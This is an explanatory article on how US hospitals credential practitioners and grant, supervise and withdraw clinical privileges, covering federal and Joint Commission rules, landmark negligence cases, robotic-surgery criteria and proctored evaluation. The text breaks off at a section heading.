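# Medical credentialing and clinical privileging: how hospitals grant, supervise and withdraw permission to perform procedures

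## What are credentialing and privileging, and why does each hospital do its own?

In credentialing, a hospital collects and verifies a practitioner's licence, training, experience and record. In privileging, it then decides which specific procedures or types of care that practitioner may provide on its premises. Each permission is called a clinical privilege, and the hospital later renews, limits or withdraws it. Doctors hold most privileges, but nurse practitioners, physician assistants, midwives, dentists and others can hold them too. In the United States, where the rules are most explicit, each hospital does its own credentialing and privileging, even when another hospital nearby has already checked the same surgeon.

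### One surgeon, four kinds of approval

A hypothetical general surgeon has just finished residency, the years of supervised hospital training after medical school, and accepted a post at a community hospital. She wants to remove gallbladders, repair hernias and operate on the bowel with a surgical robot.

Her state licence comes first. It covers all of medicine and surgery, so it would let her practise as a psychiatrist or remove a brain tumour if a hospital allowed it. But as Olszyk (2024) points out in *Hospital Credentialing for the CMO*, states license doctors without establishing their competence to perform a specific procedure or authorising them to do it in a specific facility.

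Board certification is narrower. A private specialty board, in her case the American Board of Surgery, certifies that she completed approved training and passed its examinations. Certification does not itself give her permission to do anything. A hospital may require it, but may not rely on it alone when granting privileges. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, told its inspectors in a memorandum, *Requirements for Hospital Medical Staff Privileging* (2004), that neither a licence nor a certificate is enough on its own to justify any privilege.

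The hospital then credentials her. Under the 2026 requirements of the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, the hospital must confirm her licence, training and current competence with the primary source where feasible, such as the state board or residency programme, or through an organisation that specialises in such checks. It also compares her photo identification with the paperwork. It queries the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB), the federal register of malpractice payments and adverse actions, and obtains references from colleagues in her own discipline who know her work personally. She still may not operate once the hospital has verified her file.

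Only privileging changes that, and she asks for each privilege, or group of privileges, on a form. *Surgery delineation of privileges* (2018), the form from the Minnesota health system HealthPartners, is 25 pages long. It begins with a core of general surgical privileges, and applicants attach case logs where documentation is required. Her hospital might let her perform gallbladder and hernia operations but not use the robot until she can document more cases. CMS expects hospitals to make such distinctions. A hospital can draw up a standard list for general surgeons, but it has to assess each surgeon's ability to perform every item and strike out those she cannot do.

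Whether a privilege is granted also depends on the hospital. Before granting one, a hospital accredited by the Joint Commission must establish that it has, or will have within a stated time, the space, equipment, staff and money to support the procedure. CMS goes further and bars privileges for anything the hospital does not do, so even a skilled robotic surgeon cannot get robotic privileges at a hospital without a robot. This is the first reason a privilege granted at one hospital does not transfer to another.

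### Who decides

An application typically goes through four stages. The department chair, here the chief of surgery, reads the file and judges whether the surgeon's training and case numbers support the procedures she wants to perform. A credentials committee of doctors from several specialties then reviews the file and the chair's opinion. The medical executive committee, which acts for the whole medical staff, uses these reviews to make a formal recommendation. The hospital's governing body, its board, makes the decision.

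Some of these steps are more binding than others. Federal regulation requires the medical staff, the self-governing body of practitioners in the hospital, to make a recommendation and the hospital's board to decide. The Joint Commission also requires an executive committee, and most of the committee's voting members must be fully licensed doctors who actively practise in the hospital. The hospital's chief executive attends the committee's meetings, with or without a vote. The department chair's review and the credentials committee come from each hospital's bylaws, the rules that the medical staff adopts and the board approves. A small hospital may combine or skip these two steps.

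Doctors recommend whether to grant privileges, but the hospital's board decides. One reason for this split is that surgeons can interpret another surgeon's case log, while the board, which is legally responsible for what happens in the hospital, is made up largely of lay people who cannot. The other reason is to limit conflicts of interest. The doctors who review an applicant may be her future partners or compete with her for patients, so if they also made the final decision, they could shut out a rival or approve a friend too easily.

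This division of authority also limits the board. CMS guidance requires the board's decisions to be consistent with the medical staff's established criteria, according to *Medicare Conditions of Participation (CoPs) Specific to the Hospital Medical Staff* (2020), a compilation of regulations and guidance by NAMSS, the professional association for credentialing staff. The board can therefore reject a recommendation, but it cannot bypass the doctors' assessment or make up its own criteria. Neither the board nor the medical staff can amend the bylaws alone.

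It is less certain how much independent scrutiny the board adds, and its review of routine files can be brief. Doctors assemble the file and write the recommendation, and board members have little to question when that recommendation is favorable. The Joint Commission also allows a fast track, in which the board delegates the decision to as few as two of its voting members. The fast track is not available if the application is incomplete or if the executive committee's recommendation is adverse or carries limitations, and trouble at an earlier hospital usually rules it out too.

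### The federal rules, and accreditation as proof

To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet the conditions of participation, a set of federal rules in part 482 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Two of these rules govern privileging. One, section 482.12 (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, *Condition of participation*, 2021), makes the governing body legally responsible for the hospital's conduct. The governing body appoints the medical staff after considering the recommendations of existing members, and must ensure that the selection criteria are character, competence, training, experience and judgement. It may not let privileges depend solely on certification or membership of a specialty society.

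Section 482.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the medical staff to examine candidates' credentials, make recommendations, appraise its members periodically, and keep bylaws that contain the criteria for privileges and a procedure for applying them to individuals. These provisions have been stable. When CMS revised its inspectors' manual in *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026), it did not change the guidance on section 482.12, and under section 482.22 it changed only the parts on assessing outpatients before procedures.

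Each hospital has to reach its own decision because the duty falls on its governing body. The regulations relax this rule in two cases. A hospital that buys telemedicine services, such as remote reading of scans, may rely on the credentialing and privileging done at the distant site, though its own board still grants the privileges. In return, it must review the remote doctors' performance and send the results to the distant site, including every adverse event arising from their services and every complaint. Hospitals in one chain may share a single medical staff, but only if the doctors at each hospital vote for it, and the shared staff must take account of differences between the hospitals' patients and services.

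Most hospitals prove that they comply through accreditation. CMS has approved the Joint Commission to judge on its behalf whether hospitals meet the conditions, as ASHE's *Joint Commission Standards Receive Significant Updates* explains. More than 80% of US hospitals and health systems use the Joint Commission, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. An accredited hospital has "deemed status", which means CMS treats it as compliant without a routine government inspection. CMS can still send inspectors after a complaint or to check the accreditor's work, and it can take the status away.

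Accreditation also requires more than the regulations do, and a good part of what American doctors think of as the law of privileging is actually the rules of a private non-profit organisation, the Joint Commission. In its 2026 requirements, each item that implements a Medicare condition is marked with that condition's number. The items on periodic appraisal and on examining credentials have such a number, but those that require a special evaluation of every new privilege, cap temporary privileges at 120 days and give practitioners a fair hearing do not.

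Effective 1 January 2026, the Joint Commission cut its hospital requirements from 1,551 to 774. Its announcement (Joint Commission, 2025) counted 714 removals, slightly fewer than the 777 those totals imply. The American Hospital Association cautioned its members that the requirements had been consolidated into broader categories, not eliminated. For privileging, mostly the numbering has changed. The Joint Commission's webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025) describes a medical staff chapter of 23 renumbered standards with no new concepts and unchanged expectations, though across the manual some detail moved into a separate guide for surveyors. The standard on evaluating new privileges, cited in older literature as MS.08.01.01, is now MS.18.02.01.

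### How hospitals came to be responsible

Credentialing in American hospitals began informally. Nineteenth-century hospitals needed doctors to bring them patients, and by Olszyk's account a licence and a letter of introduction were typically enough to join the staff. The American College of Surgeons, a professional society, set out to change this with a one-page Minimum Standard for hospitals, which it drew up between 1917 and 1919. The standard called for an organised medical staff, made up only of licensed, competent doctors of good character, who would meet regularly to review their clinical work. When the college first inspected 692 larger hospitals, only 89 passed. In 1951 it joined with other medical and hospital associations to found what is now the Joint Commission, and in 1965 Congress wrote the commission's accreditation into the new Medicare law.

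The case that accounts of the subject usually mention came the same year. In November 1960 an 18-year-old, Dorrence Darling, broke his leg in a college football game, and the doctor on emergency call at Charleston Community Memorial Hospital in Illinois put it in plaster. Darling was soon in great pain, and his toes swelled, darkened and went cold. Over the next three days the doctor notched the cast and then split it, cutting the leg on both sides with the saw, and a stench filled the room. Nobody called in a consultant. Two weeks after the injury Darling went to a hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons tried to save the leg but eventually amputated it below the knee.

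In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the hospital argued that only individuals can practise medicine, so it was "powerless under the law to forbid or command any act by a physician", and that its duty ended once it had chosen its doctors with reasonable care. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected that argument and upheld a judgment of $110,000. The court also held that the jury could consider the hospital's own bylaws and the accreditation standards as evidence of what a hospital ought to do, though not as conclusive proof. From then on, if a hospital wrote a rule for supervising its doctors and ignored it, the opposing lawyer could use that rule as evidence against the hospital.

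The court upheld the verdict in Darling on two grounds: the nurses had failed to watch the leg and raise the alarm, and the hospital had failed to review the treatment or require a consultation. Darling's lawyers also claimed that the hospital should never have let this doctor do orthopaedic work, which is a complaint about privileging, but the justices found it unnecessary to rule on that. The case established a duty to supervise, though later writers often credit it with more. The hospital had itself conceded that it had a duty to select doctors carefully.

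Negligent credentialing is the claim that a hospital harmed a patient by admitting or keeping a doctor it should have known to be unfit. *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981) established the claim more firmly. A hip operation had left a patient's thigh muscles paralysed. Other hospitals had restricted or refused the surgeon's privileges, but Misericordia had not asked them. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held the hospital liable for failing to find what a proper check would have revealed. Courts in many other states followed, but not every state accepts the claim, and Utah's legislature abolished it in 2011. Where the claim applies, it gives a hospital a strong reason not to trust another hospital's approval, because relying on that approval is a poor defence.

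The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 gave doctors who judge their colleagues conditional protection from lawsuits and created the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). In 2007 the Joint Commission completed the present system by moving hospitals away from a paper check every two years and introducing two kinds of review. Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) is a time-limited evaluation of new or questioned privileges, and ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE) is a recurring review of every privileged practitioner's performance data.

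### Britain and Australia

British regulators tie the recurring check to the licence. Since December 2012 every practising doctor has had to revalidate, normally every five years. A senior doctor known as a responsible officer, usually at the organisation where the doctor works, makes a recommendation based on annual appraisals, and the General Medical Council, the national regulator, decides. American hospitals also separate recommending from deciding, but the British decision is national and covers the doctor's whole practice. A surgeon who loses the licence therefore cannot continue practising by moving to another British hospital, as an American surgeon who loses privileges at one hospital sometimes can. Revalidation does little to establish whether a surgeon should be performing a particular kind of procedure, such as robotic surgery. What a consultant does in a particular National Health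 Service hospital depends mainly on the job description, an agreed job plan and local management. These hospitals do not generally issue lists of permitted procedures, though private hospitals do grant "practising privileges".

Australia is closer to the American model. Doctors register nationally, and each health service then verifies their credentials and defines their "scope of clinical practice", the range of work they may do there. National safety standards require the service to review that scope periodically and whenever it introduces or substantially changes a procedure or technology.

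### The states of a privilege

An American privilege can pass through seven states. Hospitals vary in their labels, and not every privilege goes through all of them.

| State | What the practitioner may do | How the privilege gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | Nothing yet | The practitioner applies and the hospital verifies the file |
| Temporary | Perform the procedure for a short, fixed period | The chief executive grants it on the recommendation of the medical staff president |
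| Provisional | Perform it while the initial evaluation (FPPE) runs | The governing body grants a new privilege |
| Full | Perform it subject to routine review (OPPE) | The initial evaluation ends satisfactorily |
| Limited | Perform part of it, or only on conditions such as a second surgeon's presence | The hospital narrows the privilege |
| Suspended | Nothing for the time being | The hospital acts at once to protect patients, or an event named in the bylaws, such as a lapsed licence, triggers it |
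| Revoked | Nothing | The governing body withdraws the privilege, with a right to a fair hearing |

Only the board can grant privileges, except for temporary ones, which still require two people to agree. The Joint Commission allows temporary privileges in two situations. An applicant whose file is complete and awaiting review can have them for up to 120 days, provided that she has never lost privileges involuntarily or faced a successful challenge to her licence. When patients urgently need a particular skill, the medical staff needs to verify only current licensure and competence, and the bylaws set the time limit.

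Even full privileges expire. In 2004, CMS told inspectors to expect a reappraisal at least every 24 months. Its later guidance only recommends that interval, and the Joint Commission now allows three years unless the law sets a shorter term. Each privilege has its own status, so one surgeon can hold several privileges with different statuses. The surgeon with the robot might hold full privileges for gallbladder surgery and provisional ones for robotic bowel surgery. If her first robotic cases went badly, the hospital could suspend those provisional privileges and still let her repair hernias.

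## How does a hospital decide who may perform which procedure?

The newly trained general surgeon fills in the application forms, but most of the evidence in her file has to come from other people. The hospital then compares that evidence with criteria it wrote before she applied. Federal rules and accreditation standards cover the evidence in detail but leave most of the criteria to each hospital, so two hospitals can reach different decisions on the same file.

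### One application from start to finish

The applicant submits the privilege form along with an account of her training, a case log, and a statement that she has no health problems that could affect her ability to perform the procedures she is requesting. The Joint Commission requires the health statement, and the hospital's criteria must also cover evidence of her physical ability. The standards do not prescribe a medical examination, so the hospital relies a good deal on her candour and on what her referees know.

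The hospital then checks her credentials directly with the primary sources. This guards against forged certificates and against genuine documents that are out of date, such as a licence that the state board suspended last month. The hospital checks the licence again whenever it renews or revises her privileges and whenever the licence expires. It must also verify her current competence, which no register records. For a surgeon straight from residency, the closest thing to a primary source is the director of her training programme. If she had practised elsewhere, the hospital would also have to consider any performance data it could get from organisations where she currently held privileges.

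Hospitals query the NPDB to find problems that neither the applicant nor her referees mention. In the Misericordia case, the hospital could have learned of the surgeon's restrictions only by asking his other hospitals one at a time. A hospital today sends a single query, although the response contains only what others have reported to the NPDB. Federal law requires a query when a practitioner first applies, every two years after that, and when she asks for additional privileges.

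References have to address six things: medical and clinical knowledge, technical and clinical skills, clinical judgement, interpersonal skills, communication skills and professionalism. The last three concern how the practitioner behaves towards other people, which a case log cannot show. Every new applicant needs these references. At renewal, the hospital needs them only if it has too little data of its own, typically because the practitioner has done little work there.

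The chief of surgery can now compare the file with the criteria. If the hospital requires ten robotic bowel operations and the surgeon has logged six, the chief can hold back the robotic privilege and send the other requests through the committees to the board. Under Joint Commission rules, the decision must be objective and evidence-based and may not consider gender, race, creed or national origin. The hospital must also decide within the time limit in its bylaws or policies.

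Once the board has decided, the hospital must tell the surgeon and the departments where she will work what she may do (CMS, 2004). The surgical service also keeps a current roster of each practitioner's surgical privileges, so the staff who book operating rooms can check requests against it. They do not always check. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) lists practitioners working outside their privileges among surveyors' most frequent medical staff findings of 2025.

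### How finely to divide a surgeon's work

Some hospitals use an itemised list, on which the surgeon requests each operation by name and the hospital judges each request separately. This treats skill as specific to the operation, so having removed two hundred gallbladders does not support a surgeon's request to remove spleens. The method is cautious, but the forms become very long, and few surgeons have enough recent cases of rare operations to provide much evidence of skill. The hospital also has to decide whether each new variant of a listed operation needs its own entry.

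A "core" privilege covers the operations that anyone trained in the specialty should be able to perform. This assumes that completing the training predicts competence in every one of them, which is plausible for a new graduate, who has recently done most of them under supervision, but less so twenty years later. Babu, Liau and Meyer (2017), in *Recognized focused practice*, observe that neurosurgeons tend to narrow their practice as they advance in their careers. A neurosurgeon who now operates only on spines may still hold a core privilege that includes brain tumours. The specialty's certifying board has considered recognising narrower fields, but when Babu and colleagues surveyed 4,899 neurosurgeons, 30% of the 1,449 who replied saw value in such recognition for themselves and 49% saw none.

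Regulators accept the bundles but not the assumption behind them. CMS requires a hospital to assess every item on a standard list, including the items in a core, and the Joint Commission's *Privileging Process*, guidance last reviewed in 2022, sets the same requirement. Under that guidance, the applicant must also be able to request deletions, and the hospital must notify her in detail of any changes. Read literally, these rules mean that a core differs from an itemised list only in having a shorter form. Committees probably don't check each item for a routine applicant, since a programme director's letter supports the bundle much better than it supports any single item.

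Hospitals commonly require separate privileges for operations that are risky, rare or new, which makes sense where ordinary training does not predict performance. For robotic surgery, the usual assumption is that knowledge of the operation carries over from open surgery but control of the machine does not. The American Urological Association's *Robotic Surgery (Urologic) Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2009), reaffirmed in 2018, follows this assumption. A surgeon without robotic training should already hold privileges for the operation by open or laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery. Once she has unrestricted robotic privileges for one operation, she may use the robot for any other that she is already privileged to do by another route. The hospital will have checked her control of the robot and her knowledge of the second operation, but it may never have checked whether she can perform that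 operation with the robot.

### Who sets the criteria, and who gains from them

The medical staff recommends criteria and the hospital's board approves them. The criteria usually combine training with a number of recent cases, and often include board certification. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Statement on Clinical Privileges for the Non-Physician Anesthesia Provider* (2023), which covers nurse anaesthetists and anaesthesiologist assistants, is a careful example. It recommends that applicants document tasks they performed themselves, not ones they observed, that the hospital assess the number and quality of those performed in the past two years, and that applicants have training in dealing with the complications. SAGES, a society of gastrointestinal surgeons, similarly says that surgeons who operate through small incisions must be able to switch immediately to a traditional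 open operation.

The people best able to write such criteria often have a stake in them. The American Society of Anesthesiologists wants a doctor-led anaesthesia service to consider and grant the privileges of nurse anaesthetists, who in some settings compete with the society's members for work. Family doctors who deliver babies worry that obstetricians will keep them out. The American Academy of Family Physicians (1997) holds that a hospital's family medicine department should recommend privileges within its field directly to the credentials committee, without any other department's approval. Each side can argue from patient safety, and a lay board is poorly placed to tell a safety argument from a commercial one. CMS guidance compiled by NAMSS (2020) offers some protection by requiring bylaws on privileges to apply equally to all practitioners in a professional category. A family doctor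 could cite this requirement to challenge a rule that accepts only one specialty's training and ignores the cases she has done.

"Economic credentialing" is the American Medical Association's disapproving term for decisions based on economic criteria unrelated to quality of care or competence. The standard example is a hospital that refuses privileges to surgeons who own a competing surgical centre. The Joint Commission's standard does not clearly forbid this, since it requires decisions to include criteria directly related to quality but does not exclude other criteria. Economic and quality motives can be hard to separate. Stony Brook Medicine (2019), a teaching hospital in New York State, limited robotic privileges to full-time faculty to secure enough patients and good use of resources for its teaching programmes. Ensuring that each surgeon treats enough patients is a safety reason, but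 the rule also excludes highly experienced private surgeons.

### Case volume and outcomes

Hospitals ask for recent case numbers partly because surgeons and hospitals that frequently perform an operation tend to have better results. Much of the American evidence comes from Medicare claims. *Hospital Volume and Surgical Mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer and colleagues, 2002) compared death rates across 2.5 million operations of 14 kinds, performed between 1994 and 1999, and adjusted for differences between patients. Mortality was lower at hospitals with higher volumes for all 14, but the size of the difference varied widely. After removal of part of the pancreas, 16.3% of patients died at the hospitals with the lowest volumes and 3.8% at those with the highest. For carotid endarterectomy, which clears a main artery in the neck, the figures were 1.7% and 1.5%.

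A credentials committee needs to know how often the surgeon performs an operation, as well as how often the hospital does. In *Surgeon Volume and Operative Mortality in the United States* (2003), Birkmeyer and colleagues studied 474,108 Medicare patients who had one of eight operations in 1998 or 1999. For every operation, patients of low-volume surgeons were more likely to die. Their odds of death were 1.24 times those of high-volume surgeons' patients for lung resection and 3.61 times for pancreatic resection. Surgeon volume accounted for all of the apparent effect of hospital volume in aortic valve replacement, but only about a quarter of it in lung resection, where intensive care and nursing may matter more.

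Both studies are observational. Good surgeons may attract more referrals, in which case high volume is partly a result of skill, and requiring a minimum volume would not make surgeons more skilled. Claims data also contain little information about how ill each patient was. Using records from Ontario, Urbach and Baxter (2004) found in *Does it matter what a hospital is "high volume" for?* that deaths after most of the complex operations they studied also fell as a hospital's volume of other complex operations rose. Volume therefore seems to partly reflect the general quality of a large surgical hospital, which a minimum for each procedure captures only indirectly.

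In 2015 three American hospital systems, Dartmouth-Hitchcock, Johns Hopkins and the University of Michigan, pledged to restrict ten procedures to hospitals and surgeons that performed a minimum number each year. For pancreatic surgery, the minimums were 20 operations per hospital and five per surgeon. Supporters argued that such rules might prevent deaths. Critics replied that any cut-off is arbitrary and that a rural surgeon who loses planned operations may leave, and the town would then lose its emergency cover.

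The higher the minimum number of operations a hospital must perform each year, the more access suffers. *Regionalization of High-Risk Surgery and Implications for Patient Travel Times* (2003) modelled this effect for pancreatic and oesophageal cancer surgery. With minimums of one or two operations a year, about 15% of patients would have to change hospital, mostly with little extra travel. With minimums above 16 pancreatic or 19 oesophageal operations a year, about 80% would have to change, and more than half of those would travel over an hour longer. Rural patients would be worst affected. The case for minimums is strongest for rare, dangerous operations that patients can plan and travel for. It is much weaker for hernias, and for emergencies where the journey itself is a risk.

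### Adding the robot

An established surgeon who wants to start using a robot has a record only of operating without one. The American Urological Association treats such surgeons differently from recent graduates. A urologist who learned robotic surgery in residency should have completed at least 20 robotic cases and worked at the console for a key part of at least ten of them, and the programme director must confirm her competence. A urologist without that training should complete a structured programme, which can include online modules with a pass mark of 80%, observation of an experienced robotic surgeon, practice on simulators or models, and proctored operations on patients. Peers at her hospital can then review her first results.

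Other guidelines also set a minimum for how many operations the surgeon already performs. *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* includes in its general requirements at least 20 relevant open and laparoscopic operations, with acceptable results, in the past 12 months. According to *Flight plan for robotic surgery credentialing* (2014), the AAGL, a society of gynaecological surgeons, would not train a surgeon who does fewer than about 20 major cases a year, because she would take too long to get through the learning curve.

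None of this binds a hospital. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review of litigation and complications, identifies the lack of a universal, mandatory standard as the largest contributor to legal risk in robotic surgery. It cites a urological society's recommendation that surgeons perform 20 to 24 robotic procedures a year to keep the privilege. Hospitals' own minimums have ranged from one to 15 a year. At Stony Brook Medicine, a surgeon who misses the minimum may appeal on grounds such as sick leave, but not because she could not get enough operating room time.

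The Washington Supreme Court case *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017) concerned the consequences of a low threshold for allowing surgeons to operate with a robot. Harrison Medical Center had bought a da Vinci surgical robot from its manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, and cleared surgeons to use it after two proctored operations, the number Intuitive required in its training. Tacoma General Hospital required three and Swedish Medical Center four. Scott Bildsten, a surgeon with 15 years' experience, had removed between 80 and 100 prostates by open surgery. Experts testified that surgeons do not gain confidence with the robot until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

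In September 2008 Bildsten performed his first robotic operation without a proctor, on a man named Fred Taylor. Intuitive advised surgeons to choose simple cases at first, to pick patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt the patient steeply head down. Taylor's index was 39, he had had three such operations, and Bildsten did not use the steep tilt because of Taylor's weight. Taylor's rectum tore during the operation. Bildsten switched to open surgery and another surgeon repaired the tear, but Taylor then had respiratory and kidney failure and an infection. He was left incontinent and unable to walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

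Two more proctored cases might not have prevented this, because requiring a number of cases doesn't limit which patients the surgeon chooses. A hospital could also limit that choice by attaching conditions to a provisional privilege. For example, the AAGL's guidelines recommend that new robotic surgeons begin with simple, basic procedures and have another surgeon assist.

Taylor sued. After he died, his widow settled with the surgeons and the hospital but continued the case against Intuitive. The jury found that the company had not been negligent in warning Bildsten. The Washington Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. State law required adequate warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which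 a manufacturer meets its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The majority rejected this argument because doctors act as intermediaries between manufacturers and patients, but not between manufacturers and hospitals. It called the hospital "the gatekeeper between the physician and the use of the da Vinci System", and reasoned that a hospital cannot decide how strict its credentialing should be without knowing the risks.

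Justice Madsen, dissenting, agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning. But she argued that Taylor's widow could not sue over a duty owed to the hospital, particularly after settling her claim over the hospital's credentialing. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, called the ruling an unwarranted expansion of the law, and the law firm Morrison Foerster thought courts elsewhere were unlikely to follow it. More surprisingly, the state's hospital association sided with the manufacturer, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to determine which procedure a patient should have. That is true, but credentialing concerns whether a surgeon is ready to use a machine, and the hospital is responsible for deciding that. Intuitive's own lawyer had conceded that Harrison could not delegate this responsibility.

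The ruling concerns information and does not set the number of proctored cases a hospital should require. Harrison's figure matched one set by a company that sells the machines and has an interest in surgeons starting soon. Guidelines differ on how far to rely on such companies. Of those compared in *Robotic surgery governance structures*, one recommends a manufacturer-approved curriculum for the particular robot, while another combines training on the particular robot with skills that apply to any robot. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) acknowledges that no data connect the credentialing process to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes, and that many hospitals use the number of proctored cases as a stand-in for proficiency.

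### Shortcuts and their limits

The general surgeon may be able to start work on temporary privileges before the committees have met. The hospital must still complete almost all the usual checks before granting them, including verifying her licence, training or experience, competence and ability, and evaluating the results of an NPDB query. The checks are lighter for urgent needs, such as when a hospital's only anaesthetist has fallen ill, but federal law still requires an NPDB query.

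Expedited approval, which shortens only the board's part of the process, is more lenient towards a bad record than temporary privileges are. An involuntary loss of privileges elsewhere rules out temporary privileges, but for expedited approval the hospital considers it case by case and usually sends the file to the full board. The same goes for an unusual pattern, or an excessive number, of malpractice judgments. The stricter rule makes sense for temporary privileges because the applicant will be treating patients before her colleagues have finished reviewing her application.

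In a disaster, a hospital may let volunteers start work before it verifies their licences. Under the Joint Commission's *Emergency Management*, guidance from 2022 for critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, a hospital may grant disaster privileges only after activating its emergency plan. A volunteer must show government-issued photo identification and one further proof, such as a current licence, a hospital identity card, or confirmation from a staff member who knows her work. The hospital must verify her licence with the primary source once the disaster is under control or within 72 hours of her arrival, whichever comes first. It must also oversee her performance and decide within 72 hours whether she may continue. A summary of the emergency standards by the AFT, a trade union, gives the same deadline for checking licences. The 2026 standard on emergency staffing no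 longer sets out these steps, though it still requires a plan for using volunteers.

The telemedicine exception helps hospitals that could not easily assess the practitioner themselves. A rural hospital that buys stroke consultations by video may have no neurologist of its own, and so nobody well placed to assess one. Under section 482.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it may rely on the distant hospital's decision only if a written agreement ensures that the distant hospital takes part in Medicare. The agreement must also ensure that the neurologist holds privileges there, that the distant hospital supplies a current list of those privileges, and that the neurologist has a licence that the patients' state issues or recognises. If the supplier is a telemedicine company instead of a hospital, its credentialing must meet the same federal standards that apply to hospitals. The rural hospital's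 doctors must still recommend which services are suitable for video, because the distant hospital's approval covers the neurologist but not conditions at the rural hospital.

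## How are new privileges supervised?

The hospital must now check how the general surgeon uses her privileges, whichever route she took to get them. Her file documented operations she had done elsewhere, with other teams and equipment. Accredited hospitals gather their own evidence through focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) while she is already treating patients.

### The rule

The Joint Commission requires a period of focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) for every initially requested privilege. This covers everything a new applicant requests and anything an established practitioner adds later, so a surgeon with twenty years at the same hospital goes through FPPE when she adds robotic surgery. The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)*, guidance last reviewed in 2022, allows no exemption for board certification, documented experience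 or reputation. FPPE is meant to give the hospital its own evidence of a practitioner's performance, which it lacks for new arrivals, however well known they are.

FPPE begins when the practitioner receives the privilege, even a temporary one. In the guidance's example, a hospital grants temporary privileges on 1 July, and the evaluation starts that day even though the board does not meet until 15 September.

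The hospital must design the process in advance and apply it consistently. Standard MS.18.02.01 requires it to define the criteria for monitoring performance, how to draw up a monitoring plan specific to the privilege, how to decide how long monitoring lasts, and when a monitor from outside the hospital is needed. The standard sets no numbers, so those in the following example are invented. For robotic bowel surgery, a hospital might have a colleague score the surgeon's technique on a set form, watch her first five operations and read the charts of the next ten. It might extend the period if the colleague had doubts, and hire an outside surgeon if nobody on the staff did such operations.

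The guidance advises hospitals to combine figures, such as infection rates, with judgements from chart reviews and conversations with nurses and surgical assistants. A count can show that a surgeon wrote her notes on time, but not whether they were any good. The evidence must include work done at the hospital. If a practitioner does little there, such as occasional on-call cover, the hospital may add data from another Medicare-certified organisation where she holds the same privileges. It still needs a process for collecting its own data.

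Stanford Health Care's *Initial Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (IFPPE) for New Providers, New Privileges* (2025) allows neonatologists at one of the three hospitals it covers to submit all their proctored cases from another facility. This is hard to reconcile with the Joint Commission's guidance unless the hospital also collects some local data or shares a Medicare certification number with the other facility.

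Many hospitals' bylaws also make new medical staff members "provisional" for 12 or 24 months. Mitchell (2023), a lawyer at the health law firm Horty Springer, warns against confusing this with FPPE. Provisional membership can run out without anyone having examined any of the member's cases. Huntington Health's *Proctoring Protocol for FPPE* (2025) sets a provisional period of 24 months but recommends completion within 120 days.

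At Stanford Health Care, a practitioner who has not completed the required cases within 12 months, or by the end of any extension, is considered to have resigned those privileges. She can reapply only with an acceptable plan for completing the evaluation. If the observer caused the delay, the department chief must correct it. A less strict hospital might let untested privileges become full ones because nobody had objected.

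Hospitals often neglect FPPE. Two of its requirements were among the ten medical staff items that Joint Commission surveyors cited most often in 2025. Vargas describes files with no record of an evaluation, unfinished evaluations, and generic forms that did not address the privileges in question. Some hospitals had used the routine review of established practitioners instead.

### What a proctor sees

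A hospital can complete a focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) by reviewing charts, but for operations it commonly relies on proctoring, in which a qualified colleague observes or reviews a practitioner's cases and reports to the hospital. *Clinical proctoring*, a policy of the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), distinguishes a proctor from a preceptor. A proctor usually only evaluates, while a preceptor teaches a new skill and has primary responsibility for the patient's care.

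In prospective proctoring, the proctor examines the patient or reviews the chart before treatment. The AAFP suggests this when it is hard to tell whether a patient needs the procedure, or when the procedure is especially risky. The proctor learns how the surgeon selects patients and plans an operation, but not how well she operates. An objection at this stage can still prevent harm. If the two disagree about the right care, UCLA Health's policy is for either of them to ask the division chief to decide. Prospective proctoring might have stopped Fred Taylor's robotic prostate operation, because neither his weight nor his earlier abdominal surgery fit the manufacturer's advice for beginners.

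In concurrent proctoring, the proctor watches the work as it happens. The AAFP recommends this for invasive procedures. A proctor in the operating room can see how the surgeon handles tissue, how she responds to unexpected bleeding and whether she knows when to stop. Much of this is never recorded in the chart.

In retrospective proctoring, the proctor reads the patient's record after the care has been given. At Stanford Health Care, the proctor may also interview staff who took part in that care. The AAFP considers retrospective proctoring usually adequate for noninvasive work. *One-Size-Fits All* (Schinasi, An-Grogan and colleagues, 2021) describes an FPPE for telemedicine at a Chicago children's hospital, in which the division head or medical director reviews a set number of each practitioner's consultations. Retrospective review is easier to schedule, but it comes too late to help the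 patient, and the proctor depends heavily on the practitioner's own notes.

Video can reduce that dependence. *Peer evaluation and feedback for invasive medical procedures* (Thai, Louden and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 studies of practising clinicians, mostly in gastroenterology. In one, by Scaffidi and colleagues (2018), assessors scored 40 colonoscopies live and from recordings, without knowing whose recordings they were watching. The live and video scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement).

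### Whether the proctor must step in

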